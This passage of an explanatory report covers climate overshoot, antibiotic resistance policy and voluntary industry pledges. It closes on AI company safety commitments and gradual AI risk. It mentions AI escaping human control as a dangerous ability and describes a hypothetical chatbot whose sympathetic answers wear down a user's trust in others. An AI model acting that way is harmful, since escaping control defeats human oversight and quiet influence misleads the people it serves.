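Returning to 1.5°C would also be much harder than staying below it. At 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tons, lowering the temperature by 0.2 to 0.3°C through carbon removal alone would require removing about 440 to 670 billion tons from the air, or 10 to 16 years of current emissions. Planting forests already removes substantial amounts, but less than deforestation releases. Newer methods, such as machines that filter carbon dioxide from the air, remove in a year what fossil fuels emit in less than 30 minutes, according to the Global Carbon Project. Forster and colleagues say that removing a ton may not fully undo the warming from emitting one if the overshoot is large. Ice sheets and species lost at the peak may not come back.

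The argument for cutting emissions holds even if the world misses the 1.5°C target, because damage rises with every fraction of a degree. Five more years of emissions at today's level add about 0.1°C to peak warming, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*. People who understood 1.5°C as the point where disaster begins, rather than as a limit on a growing risk, may conclude that it is too late to act.

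Governments have not agreed on how to respond. At the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, a draft decision expressed "deep concern" that warming would peak above 1.5°C and reaffirmed the aim of limiting how far and for how long it exceeds that level (UNFCCC, *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision*, 2026). The conference failed to adopt it (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026). In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) mainly blame the European Union, which insisted that the text mention a transition away from fossil fuels. They write for the Third World Network, which generally sides with developing countries. The Paris Agreement still commits governments to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C, but it has no rule for what they must do once warming has passed that level.

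## From 2014: antibiotic resistance becomes a matter for world politics

In 2014, about seventy years after doctors learned of antibiotic resistance, a British government review forecast that drug-resistant infections would kill 10 million people a year by 2050. Within two years the subject had reached the United Nations General Assembly. An antibiotic's harm cannot be separated from its benefit, because the drug selects for resistant bacteria by killing the others. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, is a by-product that a power station does not need.

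### How a useful dose adds to a shared cost

In a large population of bacteria, a few may carry a mutation or gene that lets them survive a drug, for example by breaking it down or pumping it out. Suppose a patient carries a billion bacteria, 100 of them resistant, and a course of treatment kills 99.99% of the rest. About 100,000 susceptible bacteria survive alongside the 100 resistant ones, so the resistant share rises from one in ten million to one in a thousand. If the survivors multiply back to a billion in the same proportions, a second course leaves about ten resistant bacteria for every susceptible one.

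Most of the bacteria an antibiotic reaches are harmless ones in the gut, so a patient can recover fully and still carry more resistant bacteria than before. Bacteria also pass resistance genes to one another, even between species, often on small loops of DNA that carry resistance to several drugs. Travellers, animals, food and dirty water then spread the resistant bacteria to people who never took the drug.

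Suppose each course of antibiotics adds $10 to the world's future medical costs, spread over so many people that the patient pays almost none of it. Someone with bacterial pneumonia should still take the drug, because it may save their life. Someone with a cold gets only reassurance from it, since antibiotics do not work on viruses, but may take it anyway because other people pay.

Unlike lead in gasoline, antibiotics should therefore not be eliminated, and a phase-out like the one for CFCs would be a disaster. The UN General Assembly's *Political declaration of the high-level meeting on antimicrobial resistance* (2024) notes that lack of access to suitable drugs and diagnostic tests kills more people than resistance does.

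### Fleming and Swann

Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned of antibiotic resistance in his Nobel lecture in December 1945. He imagined a man who takes too little penicillin for a sore throat, which makes the bacteria resistant. The man then infects his wife, and she dies. Fleming blamed the husband's negligence, although correct doses also select for resistance.

Farmers found that small amounts of antibiotics in feed made pigs and chickens grow faster. In 1969 a British committee under the biologist Michael Swann recommended that farmers use drugs important to human medicine only on a vet's prescription. Britain restricted penicillin and tetracyclines in feed in 1971, but vets could still prescribe them, and companies could sell growth promoters that doctors did not use. One of these, avoparcin, is closely related chemically to vancomycin, which hospitals later relied on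 when other drugs failed.

### What the bans on growth promoters did

Denmark banned avoparcin in 1995, after researchers found vancomycin-resistant enterococci in farm animals. These gut bacteria can cause serious infections in hospital patients. The government banned another growth promoter, virginiamycin, in 1998, and farmers gave up the rest by the end of 1999. Frank Aarestrup and colleagues reported in 2001 how resistance changed in one species, *Enterococcus faecium*:

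| Drug | Animals | Resistant samples before | Resistant samples in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vancomycin group, including avoparcin** | Chickens | 72.7% (1995) | 5.8% |
| **Vancomycin group, including avoparcin** | Pigs | About 20% (1995–1997) | 6.0% |
| **Virginiamycin** | Chickens | 66.2% (1997) | 33.9% |
| **Avilamycin** | Chickens | 77.4% (1996) | 4.8% |

At first, the avoparcin ban did not reduce vancomycin resistance in pigs, because their bacteria carried the gene for it on the same piece of DNA as a gene for resistance to tylosin, a drug that pig farmers were still using. Vancomycin resistance fell only after farmers cut back on tylosin in 1998 and 1999.

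Total antibiotic use in Danish farm animals dropped from about 205 tons in 1994 to 94 tons in 2001. A World Health Organization (WHO) review panel found little harm to chickens or older pigs. Newly weaned piglets had more diarrhoea, so vets treated them more often, and the cost of producing a pig rose by about 1%.

The European Union banned the last four antibiotic growth promoters in January 2006. The effect on total use is hard to establish because the EU had no common sales figures at the time. In the Netherlands, vets prescribed more antibiotics as growth promoters disappeared, so total use hardly fell. Dutch sales dropped by more than half between 2009 and 2015, after the government set targets for the total amount. A farmer can give the same drug to promote growth or to prevent disease, so a ban on one purpose is easy to get around. Since 2022 the EU has also prohibited routine use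 and restricted preventive treatment.

There is less evidence that such rules protect people. In a 2017 review for WHO, Karen Tang and colleagues found that restrictions on farm use lowered the share of resistant bacteria in animals by about 15 percentage points. Studies of people also found less resistance, but they were fewer and weaker, and many covered farm workers. Vancomycin-resistant infections rose sharply in Danish hospitals in the 2010s, largely because hospital strains spread between patients, so the farm bans had addressed only one source of resistance.

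Worldwide, 71% of countries reported no use of growth promoters in 2022, and antibiotic use in animals fell by 5% between 2020 and 2022, according to the World Health Assembly's *Draft updated global action plan on antimicrobial resistance 2026–2036* (2026). But the plan warns that use in farming and food production could be 29.5% above its 2019 level by 2040.

### Ten million deaths a year

In July 2014 the British prime minister, David Cameron, commissioned a review of antimicrobial resistance under the economist Jim O'Neill. Its first report used work by the research institute RAND and the consultancy KPMG to forecast 10 million additional deaths a year by 2050, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Antimicrobial resistance will lead to an additional 10 million deaths each year*. The final report, in 2016, estimated that resistance was already killing more than 700,000 people a year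 and would cost the economy a cumulative $100 trillion by 2050, National Geographic reported.

The model multiplied numbers of bloodstream infections by resistance rates from a European surveillance network, according to *New Antibiotics for Multidrug-Resistant Bacterial Strains*. The forecast then assumed that resistance would rise sharply. De Kraker, Stewardson and Harbarth (2016), in *Will 10 Million People Die a Year due to Antimicrobial Resistance*, objected that nobody had reliable figures for infections, resistant infections or deaths caused by resistance. They accepted that the burden was large but considered forecasts built on such estimates "of questionable utility".

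*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance in 2019* (2022) gave better estimates, drawing on 471 million patient records and bacterial samples and using statistical models to cover countries without data. It separated deaths "associated with" resistance, in which the patient had a resistant infection, from deaths "attributable to" resistance, which would not have happened if the same infection had been treatable.

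Suppose a bacterium kills 1,000 people, half of the infections it causes are resistant, and resistance raises the risk of death by half. Then 600 of the dead had a resistant infection. If their infections had been treatable, 400 of them would still have died, so 600 deaths are associated with resistance and 200 are attributable to it. For 2019, the study estimated 4.95 million associated deaths and 1.27 million attributable deaths worldwide.

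*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) extended the estimates back to 1990 and forward to 2050. It forecast 1.91 million attributable deaths in 2050 (95% uncertainty interval 1.56 to 2.26 million) and 39.1 million in total from 2025 to 2050. O'Neill's figure of 10 million is more than five times the 2050 forecast, although it also includes malaria and HIV. The paper's forecast of 8.22 million associated deaths in 2050 is closer to O'Neill's figure, but not all of those deaths would be caused by resistance, because many of the patients would have died even if their infections had been treatable.

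Between 1990 and 2021, deaths from antibiotic resistance fell by more than half among children under five but rose by more than 80% among people aged 70 and over. Naghavi and colleagues expect the age-adjusted rate of deaths attributable to resistance to fall from 14.2 to 12.4 per 100,000 between 2022 and 2050. They still expect the number of deaths to rise, mainly because the population will grow and age.

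This doesn't mean that resistance is fading. Vaccines and clean water have made infections in young children rarer, but those infections have become harder to treat. Still, O'Neill's number seems to have been more useful for getting attention than for planning. Naghavi and colleagues credit it with helping to establish resistance as a pressing health threat.

### Deaths recorded under other causes

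British doctors could see lung cancer rising in the 1940s because death certificates recorded it, but resistance leaves no such record because health statistics usually assign each death to a single underlying cause. Naghavi and colleagues give the example of a cancer patient who receives chemotherapy through a tube in a vein, gets a bloodstream infection from the tube and dies. The statistics count this as a cancer death. The family may never hear that an antibiotic failed, so it has no reason to join a campaign about resistance.

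Surveillance of infections has large gaps too. WHO found that one in six laboratory-confirmed infections in its monitoring system in 2023 was resistant to standard antibiotics, according to *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025*. But 48% of countries did not report that year, and about half of those that did lacked the systems to produce reliable data.

### Paying for drugs that should stay on the shelf

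New antibiotics could replace those that fail, but a company usually earns money by selling as much of a drug as possible. Doctors want to keep a new antibiotic in reserve so that bacteria do not adapt to it, and this restraint reduces its maker's earnings. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy ten months later.

One remedy is to pay for access to a drug rather than for each course of treatment. Suppose a hospital system pays £2,000 a course. A company that needs £10 million a year must sell 5,000 courses, and earns more if it sells more. If the government pays it £10 million a year regardless of use, the company earns the same from 500 courses as from 5,000.

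England began paying for two antibiotics in roughly this way in 2022, at up to £10 million a year each. The British parliament's Public Accounts Committee, in *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025), calls the scheme "world-leading". It shows that a health service can sign such contracts, but not yet that they lead to new drugs, because companies had already developed the first two. Ten years of payments would come to at most £100 million per drug, far less than a new antibiotic typically costs to develop. Larger countries would have to contribute too, but each can benefit from a new drug that others paid for. Later versions of an American bill, the PASTEUR Act, proposed contracts of $750 million to $3 billion per drug, but the bill failed to pass in three successive Congresses.

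New drugs are also only part of the answer. Naghavi and colleagues estimated that a successful series of drugs against the hardest group of bacteria to treat would prevent 11.1 million deaths from resistance by 2050. They estimated that better care for severe infections and wider access to antibiotics would prevent 92 million deaths, including deaths unrelated to resistance.

### Promises and money since 2024

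In September 2024 governments agreed at the United Nations to cut annual deaths associated with bacterial resistance by 10% by 2030, from 4.95 million in 2019 to fewer than 4.5 million. The 2021 estimate of 4.71 million was already about halfway there, but the fall came during the COVID-19 pandemic, when people kept their distance and some patients who might have died of bacterial infections died of the virus instead. Naghavi and colleagues expect governments to miss the target unless they take new measures.

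The declaration is weaker on farming. An early draft called for cutting antibiotic use in farming and food production by at least 30% by 2030, but in the UN General Assembly's final text governments only "strive to meaningfully reduce" it. Governments also set a target of $100 million in international funding to help at least 60% of countries pay for their national plans. By comparison, Britain was spending about £140 million a year on its own programme.

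By 2024 more than 170 countries had a plan for dealing with resistance, but only about one in ten had set aside money for it in the national budget. In May 2026 the World Health Assembly adopted a new ten-year global plan, which is not legally binding and puts prevention ahead of new drugs, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHA Member States Approve Antimicrobial Resistance Strategy After Resolving Tech Transfer Debate*. Prevention avoids the central dilemma because a child who never catches pneumonia doesn't need antibiotics for it.

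But funding has been falling. ReAct's *Unlocking AMR Financing* (2025) reports that the United States has almost eliminated its previously large funding for global health since the declaration and that other donors have announced major cuts. In July 2025 Britain said it would close the Fleming Fund, which paid for laboratories and surveillance in poorer countries and helped pay for the study by Naghavi and colleagues. Fletcher's *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* (2026) reports that UN agencies working on resistance also face budget cuts.

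The 2024 declaration asked for an independent scientific panel in 2025. Four international agencies launched it on 7 December 2026 at a long-delayed ministerial conference in Abuja, Nigeria. The panel will have 30 experts, according to CIDRAP's *New AMR scientific panel aims to turn evidence into action*. The European Commission has pledged €2.5 million over three years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pledges €2.5m to global fight against deadly drug-resistant infections* (2026). The panel may improve the evidence, but governments already had enough to justify funding the plans they had written. As the conference opened, the head of WHO said that recognizing the threat was no longer the main challenge, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026).

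### Why alarm did not move governments

Cameron warned in 2014 of a return to the dark ages of medicine, and England's chief medical officer spoke of an "antibiotic apocalypse". In *Antimicrobial Resistance as a Creeping Crisis*, a chapter of the 2021 book edited by Boin and colleagues, Alina Engström asks why such language achieved so little. She argues that outbreaks draw attention to resistance at unpredictable times and places, and that the attention fades once a hospital has contained them. International organizations keep up the warnings, but national governments respond slowly.

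An outbreak can prompt strong action. When resistant *Klebsiella* bacteria spread through Israeli hospitals in 2006, the health ministry eventually required hospitals to isolate carriers and report cases, and new infections fell by almost 80% in about a year. The underlying overuse of antibiotics has no single location or ministry in charge, and responsibility for it is split among doctors, patients, farmers, drug makers and several government departments. Engström adds that news coverage often leaves out how resistance arises and who could do something about it. She also calls society's dependence on antibiotics "a blessing and a curse", because the drugs cure people now but prepare the way for a massive outbreak that nobody can cure.

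Her chapter is a single case study, so it cannot show how governments would have behaved without the warnings. The warnings may well have helped to bring about the UN meetings and national plans, but they seem not to have led governments to pay for those plans or restrict popular uses of antibiotics.

Campaigners against antibiotic resistance also lack an opponent like the tobacco companies. Health Policy Watch reports that agribusiness and vets have opposed more open reporting of drug use in animals. But most people who add to resistance are trying to treat an infection, and no company's files could reveal a deception that explains the whole problem. Even if a family learned that resistance had killed a relative, they could not say whose prescription was to blame.

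Britain's record shows that the type of use matters. The Public Accounts Committee found progress in reducing antibiotic use in animals under the government's 2019–2024 plan, but very little in reducing resistant infections in people. The government then set less ambitious targets for the next five years. Denmark's bans were easier to defend than limits on patients' treatment, because the main benefit of the banned drugs was to make pigs slightly cheaper to raise.

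## 1964 to 2026: what voluntary industry pledges achieved

Denmark banned several antibiotics used to make livestock grow faster, while the United States asked drug makers to stop selling antibiotics for that purpose. Governments often accept pledges when a harm builds slowly, because an industry can make a pledge within weeks while a law may take years. But companies may also make pledges to keep a law from passing.

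Judging a pledge fairly requires knowing whether companies promised something measurable, whether anyone outside the industry checked, and whether violators were penalized. It also requires comparing the signers with similar companies that did not sign, because companies often promise what they were going to do anyway, as many countries in the 1985 sulfur protocol did.

### Cigarette advertising and youth smoking

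In April 1964, three months after the Surgeon General's report, American cigarette makers announced an advertising code. They promised not to aim advertisements at people under 21, use models who looked younger than 25, or make health claims without approval from the code's administrator. They gave that job to Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey, who could fine a company up to $100,000.

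The code was fairly specific and had a penalty, but Meyner worked for the companies, which could leave whenever they liked. He apparently never fined anyone, and two large companies, Lorillard and American Tobacco, had withdrawn by the end of 1967.

The code may still have helped the industry in Congress. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, planned to require health warnings on packs and in advertisements. In 1965 Congress required them on packs only, and barred the commission until 1969 from requiring them in advertisements. A 1969 law banned cigarette advertising on American television and radio, according to *Reported awareness of tobacco advertising and promotion in China*. West German cigarette makers were willing to give up television advertising if the pressure for a law became too great, according to a 1969 memo cited in *Inhaling Democracy*.

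*Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* reports that a 1989 planning document for a large British tobacco company shows the industry knew voluntary agreements were ineffective. Companies promoted them anyway to prevent binding rules and gain access to governments. When Lebanese officials discussed an advertising ban in 2000, industry planners considered which marketing practices they could give up to "put the matter to bed", according to *The tobacco industry’s thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon*.

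From the 1980s, tobacco companies also ran programmes against youth smoking. These improved the industry's image and gave it a defence in lawsuits, according to *It doesn’t seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*. In a 2006 study, Melanie Wakefield and colleagues combined television ratings with surveys of more than 100,000 American students and found that company advertisements aimed at teenagers generally made no difference. Older students were more likely to have smoked in the past month where the companies had aired more advertisements urging parents to talk to their children. Unmeasured differences between areas could explain part of this, but there was no sign of a benefit. By contrast, the campaign funded by the 1998 settlement and run by an independent foundation seems to have reduced youth smoking.

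Including a numerical limit in a pledge doesn't help much if nobody checks compliance. Under their code, American alcohol companies pledge not to advertise where more than 28.4% of the audience is under the legal drinking age, but *Harmful Marketing* notes that no independent body monitors or enforces the code and that companies often disregard it.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In 1989 the industry's American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme all its members had to adopt. It covered more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Members had to work on reducing waste, for example, but King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could do this by using less paper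 in its offices. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because federal law required both to report their releases of toxic chemicals. They followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996 and weighted each plant's releases of 246 chemicals by toxicity:

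weighted emissions = sum of (pounds released / reportable quantity)

The reportable quantity is the smallest accidental spill a company must report. It ranges from one pound for the most dangerous chemicals to 5,000 pounds for the least dangerous, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. The researchers then compared each plant's emissions with the norm for its size and industry.

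Companies with higher emissions than their peers were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared companies with themselves before and after joining, but few companies joined or left during the period, so this check had little data. Neither method showed that the programme had helped. The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, and without non-members for comparison, the association could have credited the programme with the decline.

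One more favourable explanation is that members reported their emissions more completely at the start. Another is that the programme worked indirectly, by drawing campaigners' attention to companies outside it. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, who studied a longer period, estimated in 2013 that members' plants polluted about 16% more than comparable plants. In a separate study, they found that Responsible Care had cut accidents at members' plants by more than two-thirds. The results may differ because an explosion is expensive for the company that owns the plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

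The association later changed the programme. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the association pointed to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. According to a federal report cited by King in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, the research helped improve Responsible Care.

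### Net-zero targets and the banks

A company with a net-zero target promises that by a certain year it will emit no more greenhouse gas than it removes or pays others to remove. That year is often 2050, when the managers who made the promise will have retired. Google and Microsoft chose 2030, which makes their progress easier to judge. According to *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), Google's emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, and Microsoft reported a 29% rise since 2020, largely because of AI infrastructure. Both companies published these figures themselves, but neither pays a penalty if it misses its target.

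Banks can affect far more emissions through the companies they lend to than they produce themselves. In 2021 a group of them launched the Net-Zero Banking Alliance under the UN Environment Programme. Members promised to align their lending and investments with net zero by 2050, and had 18 months after joining to set targets for 2030 or sooner. The alliance had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

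*Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) tested the promise with confidential loan records from the European Central Bank. It compared how members and non-members changed their lending to polluting sectors, relative to their other lending. For example, members might cut loans to oil companies by 5% and to other borrowers by 1%, while non-members cut them by 6% and 2%. Both groups would then have moved away from oil by four percentage points, so the pledge would have made no difference.

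The study ruled out, with 95% confidence, that members had cut lending to the sectors they targeted by more than 2.6% compared with other banks. Members also did not charge polluters higher interest or finance more renewable power. Companies that borrowed from members were no more likely to set climate targets or reduce their emissions, although some bankers argue that it is better to keep lending to polluters and press them to change. The members' own ratings for environmental and social responsibility improved substantially. The data covered only the alliance's first few years, so slower effects could have appeared later.

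Some American politicians alleged that membership in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance broke antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. By the end of 2024, Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Citibank and Bank of America had announced they were leaving (Trellis, *With the NZBA in limbo, banks risk zombie net zero targets*). The alliance gave its members more flexibility in April 2025 (Argus Media, *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative*, 2025), but many large banks still left. It closed on 3 October after its remaining members voted to end it (Insurance Journal, *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members*, 2025). Later that month, a similar group for asset managers stopped requiring members to aim for net zero by 2050 (Bloomberg Law, *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals*, 2025).

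Trellis found that nearly all the banks that left the alliance appear to have kept a net-zero pledge of their own. If Sastry and colleagues are right, the alliance's end probably changed lending very little. The larger loss may be of information about what banks are doing. In a review of 36 large banks, most of those that had updated their climate policies now disclosed less, according to the Transition Pathway Initiative's *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds*.

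### Antibiotics in animal feed

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first proposed restricting penicillin and tetracyclines in animal feed in 1977. It never acted on the proposals and withdrew them in 2011 (Farm Forward, *The Most Medicated Bird on the Table*, 2026). In December 2013 it tried a voluntary approach, which it called the fastest and most efficient (FDA, 2013). It asked drug makers to stop listing growth promotion as a use on the labels of "medically important" antibiotics, those that also matter in human medicine, and to put their use in feed and water under a vet's control.

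The FDA's *Guidance for Industry #213* (2013) gave companies three months to say whether they would take part and three years to change their labels. The agency listed the affected products publicly and said it would consider further action if progress was inadequate. Farmers may use medicated feed only for purposes on the label, so once a company removed growth promotion from a product's label, using the product for that purpose became illegal.

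Within months, 25 of the 26 affected companies had agreed in writing, according to Food Poisoning Bulletin's *FDA Update on Guidance #213*. Refusing was risky for the companies because a federal judge's order still required the FDA to proceed with the restrictions it had proposed in 1977, although the agency was appealing the order and won in July 2014. Hoelzer (2017) reported in *Animal Drug Companies Fulfill Commitment to Change Antibiotic Labels* that all of the companies had complied by January 2017.

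Sales of medically important antibiotics for farm animals fell by 33% between 2016 and 2017, according to CIDRAP's *FDA reports major drop in antibiotics for food animals* (2018). Every company had signed the pledge, so there were no non-signers to compare them with. But sales of antibiotics not used in people, which the pledge did not cover, hardly changed. This suggests that the pledge caused much of the drop. Some of the drop had other causes, because sales had already begun to fall in 2016 and chicken producers were responding to customers who wanted chicken raised without these drugs.

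Sales for growth promotion fell from 5.7 million kilograms to zero, but total sales of medically important antibiotics fell by only about 2.8 million kilograms. Farmers could still buy many of the same products to prevent or treat disease, as in the Netherlands after the European ban.

Sales rose by 9% in 2018 (FDA, 2019), then stayed fairly stable until they jumped by 16% in 2024. That left them 27% below their 2015 peak, according to the FDA, but more than a quarter higher than in 2017. American meat production grew by less than 1% in 2024, so it cannot explain the jump (EWG's *Sharp rise in livestock antibiotic use threatens life-saving medications*, 2026). Farm Forward calculates that, relative to the animals' weight, sales for chickens fell by 55% between 2016 and 2024, while sales for turkeys rose by 14%.

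The companies kept their promise, but it was too narrow to control total antibiotic use. In June 2026 more than 60 organizations asked the FDA to end approvals of livestock antibiotics for disease prevention as well (Wallace 2026, *Greens’ petition targets livestock antibiotic use*). The agency has meanwhile asked drug makers to set voluntary limits on how long farmers may give antibiotics in feed, because more than 100 products had no such limit.

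Companies' pledges on factory waste are harder to judge because companies rarely publish what each plant discharges. In 2007 Swedish researchers reported that treated waste water from about 90 drug factories near Hyderabad, India, contained the antibiotic ciprofloxacin at higher concentrations than the blood of patients taking it. Thirteen companies promised in 2016 to review their own and their suppliers' plants and to set discharge limits by 2020. Their industry alliance published limits in 2018, and since 2023 plants have been able to apply for independent certification. But certification is voluntary, and many manufacturers of cheap generic drugs never joined the alliance. India proposed binding limits in 2020 but left them out of its final rules the next year.

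### AI companies

In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more had joined by July 2024. Their promises included testing their models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting their model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it.

The first version of the pledge covered only models more powerful than the industry's current best, so companies had promised nothing about new models that just matched it. The White House also created no way to monitor compliance.

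*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments. A company got a point for each indicator it had publicly shown it met by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple, which had joined last, lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

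These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company may protect its weights well and have good reason to keep the details secret, and some signers hardly develop models. The study also did not compare signers with other companies, so it cannot show whether the commitments changed behaviour.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025) assessed the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria and gave them low scores. They accepted that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but found many commitments so vague that outsiders could not tell whether a company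 had kept them.

Companies have also weakened or dropped clearer promises. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control very capable AI. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received that much. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to let it relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were ready, arguing that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors went ahead.

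Companies wrote these promises themselves and could change them without anyone else's consent. The free-riding problem Anthropic describes is also real, because the public gains little from one company's pause if a competitor releases a similar model a few months later.

### The case for pledges

Supporters of industry codes usually argue that governments have too few inspectors and that companies know their own practices best. *Complaints about Violations of Voluntary and Pharmaceutical Industry-Run Medicine Promotion Codes* sets out this argument but adds that a code may tolerate practices that benefit every company in the industry.

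Pledges can also spread good practices that save companies money or trouble, as the fall in chemical accidents suggests. In September 2023, Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a safety framework, and by the end of 2025, 12 companies had published one. Some would have written one without the Seoul summit, but its deadline probably hurried others.

A written promise gives outsiders something to check. Sastry and colleagues could test banks against the sectors the banks had named, which avoided an argument over what counts as a polluting loan. Pledges can also prepare the way for law. Stelling and colleagues note that new AI legislation increasingly builds companies' frameworks into its reporting requirements, so governments can end up enforcing promises that began as voluntary.

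### Why the threat has to last

According to the Tuck School of Business, King argues that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often on third-party checks. He mainly contrasts Responsible Care with the body that American nuclear power companies set up after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. That body inspects its members' plants, and it twice passed its findings to the federal nuclear regulator, which ordered one shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied the body closely, called the regulator its "gorilla in the closet" and considered the body highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

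Threatening to regulate a whole industry works poorly when the industry has many companies. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often suffers when one company fails to regulate itself. Suppose that keeping a pledge costs a company $5 million, and that regulation would cost it $100 million. If breaking the pledge raises the chance of regulation by ten percentage points, the company expects to lose $10 million, so it keeps the pledge. In an industry of 1,000 companies, one breach might raise the chance by only 0.1 percentage points. The expected loss is then $100,000, so the company breaks the pledge. If an outside check lets a regulator punish that company alone, the size of the industry no longer protects it.

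The FDA dealt with only 26 companies and could see on each label whether a company had complied. Keeping the promise also cost the companies little, because they could keep selling most of the same drugs for disease prevention. The threat of regulation was therefore only part of the reason they complied, and it might not have been enough to make them accept a real limit on sales.

The cigarette makers also faced a threat in 1964, but Congress removed much of it the following year, which left the companies little reason to enforce their code. The FDA kept its threat in place until the labels had changed. American politicians threatened the banks for belonging to the alliance, but no government threatened them for failing to cut their lending to polluters.

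Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so a government could more easily identify one that broke a promise than it could among 1,500 chemical companies. But it would need access to evidence that the companies now control, and the power to act against a single company without waiting for the others.

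## From 2023: AI as a gradual risk, and the institutions built for it

The promises AI companies made in 2023 and 2024 mainly concern models with dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or escaping human control. Such harm would probably happen in a single event. Around the same time, some researchers began to argue that AI could do equally severe damage gradually.

### Harm without a decisive event

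Most writing on how AI could end or permanently cripple civilization describes a sudden disaster, or what the philosopher Toby Ord calls "a single decisive event". In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that the risk can also be accumulative, with many smaller disruptions weakening a society's institutions until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. These disruptions include manipulation, disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and lost jobs, which researchers usually treat as ethical or social problems, separate from existential risk.

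Her account still has a final event, but it could be a modest shock that a healthier society would have survived. Suppose a country has a 1 in 10ˣ chance each year of a shock larger than size x. If it can withstand shocks up to size 4, its chance of collapse is 1 in 10,000 a year. If small harms lower that limit to 2, the chance rises to 1 in 100. The country would still have an 82% chance of getting through the next 20 years, so its government could easily take its survival as evidence that it was safe.

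In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) use "accumulative" to describe harms that develop through repeated use of AI. They give the hypothetical example of someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer may be sympathetic and break no rule, but together the answers make it harder for the person to consider other explanations. Li and colleagues do not claim that every chatbot has this effect.

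### How people could lose influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin by asking why economies, cultures and governments serve people at all. Part of the answer is that people vote, strike and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible reason matters more, that all these systems depend on human work and thought. If AI supplied both, the systems could drift away from what people want without anybody intending it.

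In the economy, the process starts when companies that replace staff with cheaper AI gain an advantage over competitors that do not. Copying an AI system takes only computing power, whereas training a human expert takes years. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and obey labour laws for their staff, but have few such obligations for AI. People who expect AI to take over an occupation stop training for it, which gives employers another reason to automate.

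About 60% of US GDP pays for labour, and most people depend on their earnings for the money they spend. Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers earn 60. If AI raises output to 1,000 while labour's share falls to 10%, workers earn 100. They are richer than before, but businesses now have much less reason to care what workers want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and note that rapid growth could hide it. If competition from AI for land and energy also doubled the price of everything workers buy, they would be poorer than at the start. In the extreme case, people could no longer afford basic necessities, which the paper calls absolute disempowerment.

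In culture, AI-generated writing, images and companionship would displace what people make and do for each other, and might exploit people's psychological weaknesses to influence them. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens, and AI would give it new ways to manage their opinions.

Each change would make the others harder to resist. For example, if a government tried to protect wages, companies that had grown rich on AI could spend money to change public opinion and the government's policy. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

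The argument depends heavily on its first step, that AI will replace most human work instead of creating new jobs as earlier machines did. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect this, but they also note that labour's share of US GDP has been stable for over a century.

### Opposition and the case for sudden failure

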